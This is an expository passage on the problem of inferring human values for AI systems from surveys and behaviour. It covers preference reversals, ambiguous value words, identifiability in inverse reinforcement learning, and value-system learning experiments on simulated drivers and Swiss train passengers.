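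One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed shows that this was not a slip. His safer bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. His riskier bet offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at about 386 and 385 points. He chose the safer bet on all three occasions, but each time he put a higher price on the riskier one, at 500, 650 and 550 points, compared with 400 for the safer bet. His choices and his prices would each have passed a test of reliability, although they contradict each other.

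Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to a difference in how people price bets and how they choose between them. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and possible losses. When choosing, they have no such starting point, so the prize influences them less. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the reversal again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports that the effect was no smaller when the bets were easier to compare during pricing. Reversal rates can exceed 50 per cent, according to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, but only for bets that researchers have designed to produce reversals.

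The prominence effect described earlier suggests that the weights people give to their values could behave similarly. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* applies the idea to ethics, where a reversal means people judge one treatment more ethical than another by one method and less ethical by an equivalent method.

### Noisy values or constructed ones

There are two main ways to interpret all this. People may have stable values that random error obscures, or they may construct their preferences when someone asks, as Payne and colleagues concluded. Ghafouri and colleagues add the possibility that people sometimes have no opinion and answer anyway. The three accounts lead to different predictions:

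| Test | Stable values with random error | Preferences constructed when asked | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Changes mainly on close calls | Changes when the context does | Changes without any pattern |
| Use an equivalent wording or method | No systematic shift | Systematic shift | No stable preference under either version |
| Average many answers | All methods lead to the same result | Each method can lead to a different result | The average reveals no value |

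The kidney experiments mostly fit the first account. People changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores in a model of that person's priorities, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Under Bradley–Terry, picking the same patient 86 per cent of the time corresponds to a score difference of about 1.8. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste is an unlikely explanation. Some may have held a stable view that the two patients deserved the kidney equally, and picked either.

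Preference reversals are harder to explain as random error. If errors were equally likely in both tasks, people would reverse about as often in one direction as in the other, but those who reverse usually choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher. This doesn't prove that people had no prior preference. Someone might already prefer the safer bet but be bad at pricing bets, in which case only the pricing method is biased.

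In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected, and they failed to notice in 91 per cent of these trials. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, for its accuracy.

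These people may have had real preferences but forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed 33 to 50 per cent of swaps when the answers were about their own moral and political attitudes. But Wu's result still weakens the case for relying on people's explanations, as some methods in the Dutch energy study did when choices and motivations conflicted. People can apparently give a fluent explanation for a choice they made for a different reason or didn't make.

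To separate the accounts, researchers would have to randomly vary the wording and the method, repeat each version several times with the same people, and later observe them making a decision with real consequences. If the average answers from different methods converged with more repetitions and predicted the later decision, that would be evidence of stable values. If the answers still differed by method, either people construct their preferences or at least one method is biased, and the later decision would help show which.

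Existing data do not settle whether people's answers measure their values. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which annotators had given inconsistent scores to identical content, and classed 57 per cent as answers without an opinion and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. They classed a case as lacking an opinion mainly because the content, such as a greeting, gave people nothing to have an opinion about, so the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers read the content. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore a change caused by tiredness and respect one that came from working out what matters, but the researchers conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, do not reveal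 which of the two happened.

### Values missing from the list

None of these tests checks whether the list of values includes the ones behind people's choices. A driver might prefer the motorway because no children cross it. If a researcher asked him to divide 100 points between efficiency and sustainability, he might give sustainability 80 because the motorway does better on it, even though neither value is his reason. He would give the same answer next month and under any wording, so it would pass every test of stability. But a route planner that used his answer would send him past a school whenever that saved fuel.

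Omissions like this also happen in large surveys. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure Schwartz's ten values from a Dutch panel's answers to an older questionnaire. They obtained reliable and valid indexes for every value except power and tradition, though four of the eight indexes use only one or two items. Value systems built from these indexes would leave out power and tradition, however much some respondents cared about them.

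A longer general list would omit less, but Liscio and colleagues object that such lists are too generic for most applications. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of traffic planning, where security matters and tradition does not. Priorities also change with context, so someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Schwartz's values are also usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour, according to *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025).

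Context-specific lists are the better choice for most applications, but they have drawbacks. Researchers cannot easily compare answers about energy policy with answers about traffic if the two lists differ, and they have to test reliability and invariance again for each new list. The people who draw up the list also gain influence over the result. Liscio and colleagues therefore want a representative group of stakeholders to take an active part, and to update the list over time. It would probably also help to keep a general list as a check for omissions, and to let respondents write in their own reasons, which would have allowed the driver to mention the children.

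### One word with several meanings

Even a complete list fails if people understand its words differently, as the two uHelp communities did with fairness. Abia Alonso and colleagues observe that many people associate security with gun control, while others associate it with being able to defend themselves with a gun. People in both groups could say in a survey that security is their most important value. Their answers would be identical, stable and sincere, even though the two groups hold opposite views about what the government should do.

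The simplest response is to use one shared grounding, in which security means the same thing for everyone. Researchers then have to learn only people's priorities, which they can compare directly. This works well in traffic planning, where nearly everyone takes security to mean a low risk of accidents. But in the gun debate, a shared grounding would imply that some people want the policy they oppose.

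Personal groundings let each person keep their own meaning for each value. They represent individuals more faithfully, but researchers have to learn both what each value means to each person and how much it counts. Combining people's ratings can then produce a view that nobody holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues rate actions on each value from −1 to 1. If half the population rates stricter gun control at 1 for security and the other half rates it at −1, the average is 0, which would mean that gun control makes no difference to security. The paper therefore recommends personal groundings where differences in interpretation are small. Where they are large, it suggests grouping people with similar interpretations and producing several value systems instead of one.

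It also suggests splitting the value in two. With "public security" and "personal security" as separate values, supporters of gun regulation would rank the first above the second, and supporters of gun ownership would do the opposite. Their disagreement would then be openly about priorities instead of hidden in the meaning of a word, which makes it easier to handle fairly. Tzeng and Dignum describe another dispute where splitting a value would help. One person defends a polluting factory as good for the community because it brings jobs, and another opposes it as bad for the community because it pollutes. Prosperity and a clean environment could be separate values.

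Splitting is the most promising of these options when a word covers two different concerns, but it does not help when people disagree about facts. Some gun owners believe that an armed population deters criminals and makes everybody safer. They and their opponents might all put public security first and still disagree about gun policy because they expect different consequences from it.

Researchers also have to discover that a word has several meanings, and retesting won't reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest analyzing differential item functioning, which means checking whether people from different groups who have the same overall score answer a particular question differently. This requires researchers to know which groups to compare. Interviews about how people understood the question are slower but can uncover meanings nobody expected.

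### Reflection and deliberation

When people have not worked out what they value, researchers can try to help them do so before recording their answers. The software agents that question people like Amber are meant to do this, and Liscio and colleagues also want people to discuss their values with others who hold different ones. Wu suggests that people state their criteria before committing to a choice. Discussion may also help people agree on what concepts mean. Abia Alonso and colleagues cite research in which even incomplete deliberation led people to agree on the meaning of the central concepts, although they still disagreed about what to do.

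Deliberation has known weaknesses as a method of measurement. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that discussions on unmoderated online platforms are often poor because of polarisation and because they leave some people out. Abia Alonso and colleagues add groupthink to these problems and note that the same participants may reach a different result in another discussion, which makes the method unreliable in the sense defined above. Anonymity can reduce the social pressure. In the Delphi method, for example, experts refine their judgements over several rounds of questionnaires without knowing who gave which answer.

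A more basic objection is that reflection and deliberation change the values they are supposed to measure. Wu cites some evidence for this from an experiment in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, and the participants' voting intentions shifted afterwards. If people can talk themselves into a view they never expressed, a leading question from a software agent or a confident neighbour on a panel could presumably have a similar effect.

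The charge is more serious for some purposes than for others. A planner that predicts which routes drivers will take next week needs their current values, and drivers who have spent a day discussing emissions no longer represent those who haven't. A city deciding which roads to build has more reason to want considered views, and changing people's minds may be the point of the discussion. But the information and arguments should cause those changes, not the order in which people spoke.

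Researchers could test whether a panel's conclusions depend on the particular discussion it had by randomly assigning similar people to several panels with different moderators and recording their answers before the discussion, just after it, and some months later. If the panels reached similar views and kept them, the conclusions would not depend on the particular discussion, although all the panels could still share a bias from the same briefing material. If the panels ended up far apart, a developer who adopted one panel's conclusions would be training the AI on the values of whichever group happened to meet.

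## What choices reveal about values

Watching what people do avoids some of the problems with asking them what they value. People may answer a question to please the interviewer, but that probably isn't why a driver takes the motorway every morning. An observer still has to interpret the choice, though, and many value systems could lead to the same one.

In the route example, a traveller who always takes the motorway reveals only that efficiency counts less than 8/3 (about 2.7) times as much as sustainability. A traveller who gives efficiency no weight would make the same choice as one who gives it two and a half times the weight of sustainability.

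Journeys with different trade-offs narrow the range. Suppose the traveller's true ratio is 2, as before, and an observer who doesn't know this watches four journeys:

| Journey | Motorway's loss on efficiency | Motorway's gain on sustainability | Ratio at which the routes tie | Traveller takes | Ratios still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.67 | motorway | below 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | city | 1.67 to 2.67 |
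| 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.20 | motorway | 1.67 to 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.90 | city | 1.90 to 2.20 |

An observer who could design the journeys could halve the range of possible ratios with each choice, so ten choices would shrink it about a thousandfold. Real roads don't offer every trade-off, though. Where the motorway is quicker and uses less fuel, everyone who cares about either value takes it, and the observer could watch for years and learn nothing about the ratio.

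The table also assumes that the traveller never makes a mistake. On the third journey, this traveller prefers the motorway by only 0.1 points, and one absent-minded turn towards the city would convince the observer that the ratio is above 2.2.

Oddly, a traveller who makes mistakes in a predictable way reveals more than one who makes none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this traveller would take the motorway about 55 per cent of the time on the first journey, where it is 0.2 points ahead, and 47.5 per cent of the time on the second, where it is 0.1 points behind. With enough repetitions, an observer can turn these shares back into score differences. Writing *e* for the efficiency weight and *s* for the sustainability weight gives two equations:

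0.8*s* − 0.3*e* = 0.2

0.5*s* − 0.3*e* = −0.1

The only solution is *s* = 1 and *e* = 2. We can infer how strongly the traveller prefers one route from their mistakes, which we couldn't do if their choices were perfectly consistent. But the calculation is only as reliable as the assumption that Bradley–Terry describes this traveller's mistakes.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this reasoning to series of decisions, such as the turns a driver takes at each junction. Skalse and Abate credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with the first formal statement of the problem, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good, so any behaviour is optimal.

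*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats a behavioural model as a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns the policy that a person with that reward would follow in a given environment. If *f*(*R*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*R*<sub>2</sub>), the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, and an observer cannot tell them apart even with unlimited observations in that environment. The model's ambiguity is the way it groups all possible rewards by the policy they produce, and an observer can at best identify the group that contains the person's actual reward.

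Researchers mostly use three behavioural models. The first is optimality, in which the person always takes a best action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer decisions. The chance of taking action *a* in state *s* is proportional to

exp(*β* *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q*\* is the total reward the person can expect after taking *a* and then acting optimally, and *β* measures how consistent the person is. In the third model, maximal causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

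Boltzmann-rational behaviour shows how far each action falls short of the best one. This determines the reward function except for two kinds of change, and the same two changes remain open under maximal causal entropy. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and then alters the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

*R*<sub>2</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

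Here *γ* is the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes a step later. Suppose *γ* is 1, so that later rewards count in full, and Φ is 3 on the motorway and 0 everywhere else. Joining the motorway then earns 3 extra points and leaving it loses 3. The whole journey still scores −5.4, so the traveller would make the same choices, even though an observer might conclude from the points that the traveller loves joining motorways and hates leaving them.

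The other change redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of the same action. Suppose a road is clear nine times out of ten and jammed otherwise. One reward function gives −2 in both cases, and another gives −1 when the road is clear and −11 when it is jammed. Both average −2, so they predict the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that earlier analyses missed this because they didn't let the reward depend on where an action leads.

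Optimal behaviour reveals much less about values. Even an observer who knew every action that the traveller considers best could not rule out any reward function that makes the same actions best, including one that ranks all the other actions in the wrong order.

How much an ambiguity matters depends on how the observer uses the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution, and multiplication by a positive number. So if the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer watched the person. If the observer assumes the person acts optimally, the ambiguity is harmless there only if a system will always be able to follow one of the best policies.

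Potential shaping stays harmless in a new environment as long as the discount rate is the same, because the extra points cancel out along any route, but redistribution can become harmful. If the jam becomes as likely as a clear road, the first reward function still gives an average of −2, but the second now gives −6. With an alternative road at −3, a planner using the first would stay on the old road, while one using the second would switch. To find out which reward function is right, an observer has to watch the same person where jams are more or less common. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues (2021) showed that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for maximal-entropy behaviour.

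### When the behavioural model is wrong

All of this assumes that the behavioural model is right. Skalse and Abate argue that in practice it never will be, except perhaps in very narrow settings, so they ask how wrong it can be while still leading the observer to a suitable reward. Let *g* be the true link between rewards and behaviour, and *f* the one that the observer assumes. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward *R*<sub>H</sub> for which *f*(*R*<sub>H</sub>) = *g*(*R*\*), where *R*\* is the person's true reward. The model is robust to the error if *R*<sub>H</sub> is always equivalent to *R*\*. Depending on the purpose, "equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or that they rank all policies in the same order.

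Their central lemma covers any model that would find a reward equivalent to the person's true one if its assumptions about behavior had no error. Such a model is robust if and only if the person behaves as it predicts for some reward equivalent to their true one. In symbols, the person's behavior *g*(*R*) must equal the model's prediction *f*(*t*(*R*)), where *t* is a change that preserves equivalence.

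For the Boltzmann model, this makes a wrong value of *β* harmless, because a more consistent person behaves like a less consistent one with larger rewards. Suppose the traveller is twice as consistent as the observer assumes. The motorway shares become 60 and 45 per cent, and the two equations give weights of 4 and 2. Both weights are too large, but their ratio is still 2. If the observer only needs the best policies, the Boltzmann model still works for any behaviour in which the best actions are the most frequent and every action has some chance of being chosen.

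The optimality model tolerates no error in this sense. It predicts the same behaviour for all rewards with the same best actions, so there is no different behaviour for it to tolerate.

A small systematic error can lead an observer to recommend the wrong option. Suppose the traveller's values are still 2 and 1, but habit favours the motorway as if it had 0.3 extra points. The motorway shares on the first two journeys rise to 62 and 55 per cent. An observer who doesn't allow for habit then finds *e* = 1 and *s* = 1, so the inferred ratio is half the true one. On the second journey, the traveller's values favour the city, but the observer would recommend the motorway. The mistaken weights also reproduce both shares exactly, so the observer can't detect the error from the fit.

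Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural scientists have found that both assumptions are often false. Researchers have built models with more realistic discounting or attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues found that mistaking which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic.

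More varied data can also expose a wrong model. On the third journey, the observer's mistaken weights predict that the traveller takes the motorway 65 per cent of the time, but the traveller with the habit takes it about 60 per cent. After enough journeys, the observer would notice the discrepancy and add a constant pull towards the motorway to the model. The new model would fit perfectly, but it would not show whether the pull is a habit that a route planner should correct or something the traveller values, such as a road that no children cross.

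### Telling values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that an observer can never answer this kind of question from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy *π*. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy has to find a planner and a reward function for which *p*(*R*) = *π*.

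Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces the policy *π* from every reward function always works. Any reward is therefore compatible with anything a person does. More observation cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also note that a system that guesses the reward may do at least half as badly as the worst possible mistake.

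Three extreme explanations fit any driver who always takes the motorway:

- The driver is perfectly rational and values each action for its own sake. The reward is 1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for anything else.
- The driver is perfectly anti-rational. The reward is the negative of the one above, and the driver always picks the action with the lowest reward.
- The driver is indifferent. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner would produce the same behaviour whatever the driver valued.

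The anti-rational explanation has a more general form. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then −*p* with reward −*R* produces the same behaviour as *p* with reward *R*. So for every sensible account of someone's values and biases, there is another that fits their behaviour equally well but in which they want the opposite.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be used to reproduce it, so its description cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each of the three extreme pairs needs only a few lines beyond that, so all three are close to the minimum length.

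A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments for this claim but leave it as a conjecture, partly because nobody can say exactly what makes a pair "realistic". The result about opposite values does not depend on the conjecture, because turning one pair into the other takes only two minus signs.

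The rational account might still be slightly shorter, since the anti-rational planner needs a minus sign. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, a three-bit advantage makes the rational account eight times as likely as the other. No amount of observation would change those odds, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. The advantage also depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently strange language the anti-rational account could be shorter.

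Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent driver is still among the simplest explanations when the measure includes the program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme pairs, but an observer could build new pairs by using one extreme explanation in some situations and another in others.

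Looking inside the person might work better. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds four tens, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show whether she was calculating the odds from the cards or judging Bob's manner. With a human, someone would first have to work out what each brain state means.

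### How far modest assumptions go

People seem to infer each other's values from behavior every day. If a driver misses an exit, slams a hand on the steering wheel and turns back, the passengers would all agree that the driver made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

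The most obvious assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the anti-rational driver and the indifferent one, neither of which seems plausible. It doesn't exclude the perfectly rational driver who wanted to miss the exit. To exclude that driver, the observer has to assume that people sometimes make mistakes, and then decide which actions were mistakes.

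Deciding whether the pull towards the motorway is a habit or a value matters because it can change which route a planner should recommend. A driver with a habit worth 0.3 points and a driver who values the absence of children by the same amount behave identically, and both are nearly rational. On the second journey, efficiency and sustainability together favour the city by 0.1 points. A planner should therefore send the driver with the habit through the city and the other driver along the motorway, since the value of 0.3 points outweighs the city's advantage. Modest assumptions therefore rule out absurd interpretations, but they leave open moderate ones that lead to different recommendations.

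More specific assumptions could settle the matter, but they need support from something other than the choices. One source is situations where the goal is obvious. Alice's motives would be much clearer if she knew Bob's cards. Similarly, an experimenter could pay drivers for arriving early, record their mistakes, and assume that they make the same mistakes when driving for their own reasons. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that the drivers wanted the money.

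People's own accounts are also evidence of what they want. The driver who missed the exit can say, "I meant to take that exit." But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is more behaviour, and treating it as sincere and accurate is another assumption. That assumption is usually good for a missed exit but much weaker for the reasons behind a choice, since participants in Wu's experiment fluently explained choices they had not made.

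The last source is general agreement about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research that found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational choice between two gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Agreement therefore supports judgments about easy cases better than judgments about disputed ones.

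Every inference from evidence needs assumptions, so needing them to infer values from behaviour isn't an objection in itself. Unusually, though, observing more behaviour can never correct a wrong assumption about which actions were mistakes. Developers who learn values from behaviour should therefore list the kinds of behaviour they treat as mistakes and justify each choice, ideally with the agreement of the people whose values they are learning.

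### Tests on simulated agents

The value-system learning experiments show these limits in practice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested a method on simulated firefighters. It first learns the grounding, which scores how well each option serves a value, from experts' judgements of how much better one option serves that value than another. If these judgements are exact and a chain of comparisons links all the options, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, so they rank the options in the same order.

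Comparisons that say only which option is better carry less information. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show what can go wrong with three options. Option A is best on the first value and worst on the second, option B is the reverse, and option C is in between on both. A person prefers A to B and B to C. Two groundings agree with all the comparisons on each value:

| Option | First grounding | Second grounding |
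|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the person's ranking. No weights reproduce it with the second grounding, because preferring A to B requires a larger weight on the first value, and preferring B to C requires a larger weight on the second value. A researcher who happened to learn the second grounding would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't weigh the two values at all.

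The second stage starts with a guess at a person's weights and calculates the policy that somebody with those weights would follow under the maximal-entropy model. The algorithm compares how often this policy and the person take each action in each situation, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

The firefighter simulation has 1,200 possible situations, and each run lasts 50 actions. The firefighters choose with some randomness but are more likely to choose better actions. The algorithm assumes this kind of behaviour, so *f* and *g* are the same. The algorithm recovered the weights almost exactly, as the theory would suggest.

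The researchers then tried the method on 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai's road network. Simulated drivers cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency in ten different combinations. The method learned the groundings from 7,000 comparisons for each value, and these groundings ranked every test pair correctly. The learned weights also led to exactly the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties. Yet some of the weights were clearly wrong. For one driver, who gave sustainability no weight at all, the results were:

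| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weight | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the values. Faster roads also use less fuel, so a driver who cares only about time chooses much the same routes as one who also cares about fuel. The drivers also always took the best route, which probably made the problem worse because their choices never showed how close the alternatives were.

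Even for this driver, the learned weights ranked 95 per cent of random pairs of routes correctly. The errors would matter more in a place where speed and fuel use are no longer correlated. Suppose a detour saves 1 unit of fuel, adds 0.2 units of time and does not affect comfort. The true weights score it at −0.13 and the learned weights at +0.06, so a planner using the learned weights would recommend a detour that the driver does not want.

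Simulations like these can show that an algorithm finds the right answer when one exists, and how much data it needs. They are also good at revealing ambiguity. If an observer who knows a perfectly rational driver's whole policy cannot recover the driver's weights, real data from the same roads probably won't be enough either, unless people's mistakes happen to reveal how close the alternatives were.

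A good result is less informative, because the drivers, like the firefighters, satisfy the method's assumptions. Only the listed values affect their choices, except when two options tie. Real drivers also have habits, forget roads and run late. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results would generalise to real data.

A harder test would use agents that break some of the learning algorithm's assumptions. Researchers could give simulated drivers a habit that it doesn't allow for and measure how much the learned weights change. They could also pay volunteers known amounts for saving time and fuel in a driving game. The volunteers' mistakes would be real, and the researchers would still know roughly what the weights should be.

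### A test on train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had already applied a related method to real people in 2025, though to single choices instead of sequences. They used an existing survey in which 388 train travellers in Switzerland each chose nine times between two connections. The connections differed in travel time, price, number of changes, and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

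The travellers did not say what these values meant to them. The researchers decided that a shorter trip is more time-efficient and a cheaper one more cost-efficient. They counted a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28 per cent of cases where one connection was better on only one of these measures, they used the algorithm to determine which was more comfortable.

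A single set of weights for all the travellers matched their choices 80.7 per cent of the time and put almost all the weight on comfort. This does not show that Swiss travellers care about little else, because the researchers suspect that the algorithm made use of the comparisons they had left undefined. If so, "comfort" partly stood for whatever best explained the choices, while still agreeing with every comparison the researchers had defined.

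Other versions of the method show a trade-off between predicting choices and keeping the values' meanings:

| Method, with one value system for everyone | Choices matched | Agreement with the researchers' meanings of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the meanings first, then the weights | 75.0% | complete |
| Learn both together, with priority to the meanings | 80.7% | complete |
| Learn both together, without tightening that priority during training | 89.5% | 64% for time, 90% for cost, 95% for comfort |
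| Ignore the values and fit one unlabelled score | 96.4% | around 50% or lower |

The researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. That is plausible, although a flexible network may also have fitted some of the noise in the answers. The travellers may have had values that were not on the list or understood comfort differently. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who wants the most accurate predictions from these data has to use a model whose numbers can't be interpreted.

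Travellers may also differ from one another, and one set of weights may then describe few of them well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let the algorithm sort people into groups with different weights. With three groups, the match rose to 84.5 per cent. The algorithm placed about 262 travellers in a group with 92 per cent of the weight on comfort, 88 in one with 70 per cent on time, and 38 in one with 89 per cent on cost. In later work on sequences of decisions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a society's value system in the same way, as one shared grounding, several value systems built on it, and a function that assigns each person to one of them.

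The algorithm wasn't given people's reasons for travelling, but the groups differed in trip purpose. Business trips made up 23 per cent of the time-focused group and 9 per cent of the whole sample. Shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the cost-focused group and 8 per cent of the whole sample. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the groups reflect real intentions, but it also makes it less clear that the weights describe people's values. An employer often pays for a business ticket, so a low weight on cost may only mean that the traveller wasn't paying. The same person might be in the cost-focused group when they go shopping on a Saturday, and a planner that had learned their weights from a business trip would suggest an expensive train.

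## Writing values as numbers and weights

Fixed weights on time, cost and comfort reproduced the Swiss travellers' choices much less accurately than a single unlabelled score did. The list of values may have been too short. A weighted sum may also have been the wrong way to combine them, because no set of weights can reproduce certain rankings.

A representation theorem gives conditions, called axioms, under which a certain kind of formula can reproduce a person's preferences. It also specifies how much the numbers in the formula can change and still represent the same preferences. If a person's preferences violate an axiom that the formula requires, no numbers will make the formula fit them, however much data is collected.

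### Rankings, gambles and sums

The least demanding formula gives the better of two options the higher number, which economists call ordinal utility. For a finite list of options, such a formula exists exactly when the person's preferences form a weak order, the kind of ranking that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require of a value system. A weak order is complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (the ranking is never circular). Because the researchers assume completeness, their method cannot detect that someone has no ranking of two routes. Ordinal utilities represent only the order of the options, so the traveller's scores of −5.6 and −5.4 could be replaced with 1 and 1,000, and the motorway would still rank higher.

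With infinitely many possible options, these two conditions are not enough. A traveller might put time strictly first and look at fuel only to break a tie. For each possible travel time, the formula would have to leave a gap between the numbers for a high-fuel route and a low-fuel one, and the gaps for different times could not overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, but there are more possible times than fractions, so no such formula exists. Gérard Debreu's 1954 theorem excludes such cases with a continuity condition, which roughly means that tiny changes to an option never make its rank jump.

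A planner also has to deal with uncertainty, since the city route may be clear or jammed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern therefore looked at preferences between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four axioms of their theorem. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. The others are:

- **Independence.** If a person prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of C does not change this. Someone who prefers the motorway to the city also prefers a coin toss between the motorway and a train to a coin toss between the city and that train.
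- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if each outcome can be given a utility such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose a clear city road has utility 1 and a jammed one has utility 0. If a traveller is indifferent between the motorway for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the clear road and a 30 per cent chance of the jammed one, the motorway has utility 0.7. These utilities are unique except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which can be chosen freely, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the jammed road had utility 10 and the clear road 60, the motorway would have utility 45.

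Expected utilities describe which risks a person would accept. Treating Bradley–Terry scores as expected utilities therefore requires the extra assumption that how consistently a person chooses between options shows which risks they would accept.

Neither theorem concerns separate values, because each option gets its number as a whole. Splitting the number into parts requires further conditions, which Debreu in 1960 and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964 worked out independently. Psychologists call the resulting theory conjoint measurement. With three values, the additive formula is

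*V*(route) = *v*<sub>1</sub>(efficiency) + *v*<sub>2</sub>(sustainability) + *v*<sub>3</sub>(comfort),

where each *v* is a curve that turns a level of one value into points. As *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) presents Debreu's result, such a formula exists exactly when the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. (This version needs at least three attributes that matter, along with technical conditions such as continuity.)

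Mutual preferential independence means that the levels of some values never affect how a person trades off the others. It is natural to assume that people prefer to use less fuel whatever the travel time, but much more demanding to assume that they trade time against fuel at the same rate on smooth and rough roads. If someone would accept ten extra minutes to save a litre of fuel in a comfortable seat, but not while being shaken about, no additive formula for time, fuel and comfort can represent their preferences.

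With two values, as in the route example, the main extra condition is double cancellation. Suppose a traveller prefers 30 minutes and 2 litres to 20 minutes and 3 litres, and prefers 40 minutes and 3 litres to 30 minutes and 4 litres. Any additive formula that fits these preferences must also rank 40 minutes and 2 litres above 20 minutes and 4 litres. The traveller could reject this without contradicting themselves, perhaps because 40 minutes makes them late. Their ranking would be complete and transitive, but no additive formula could express it.

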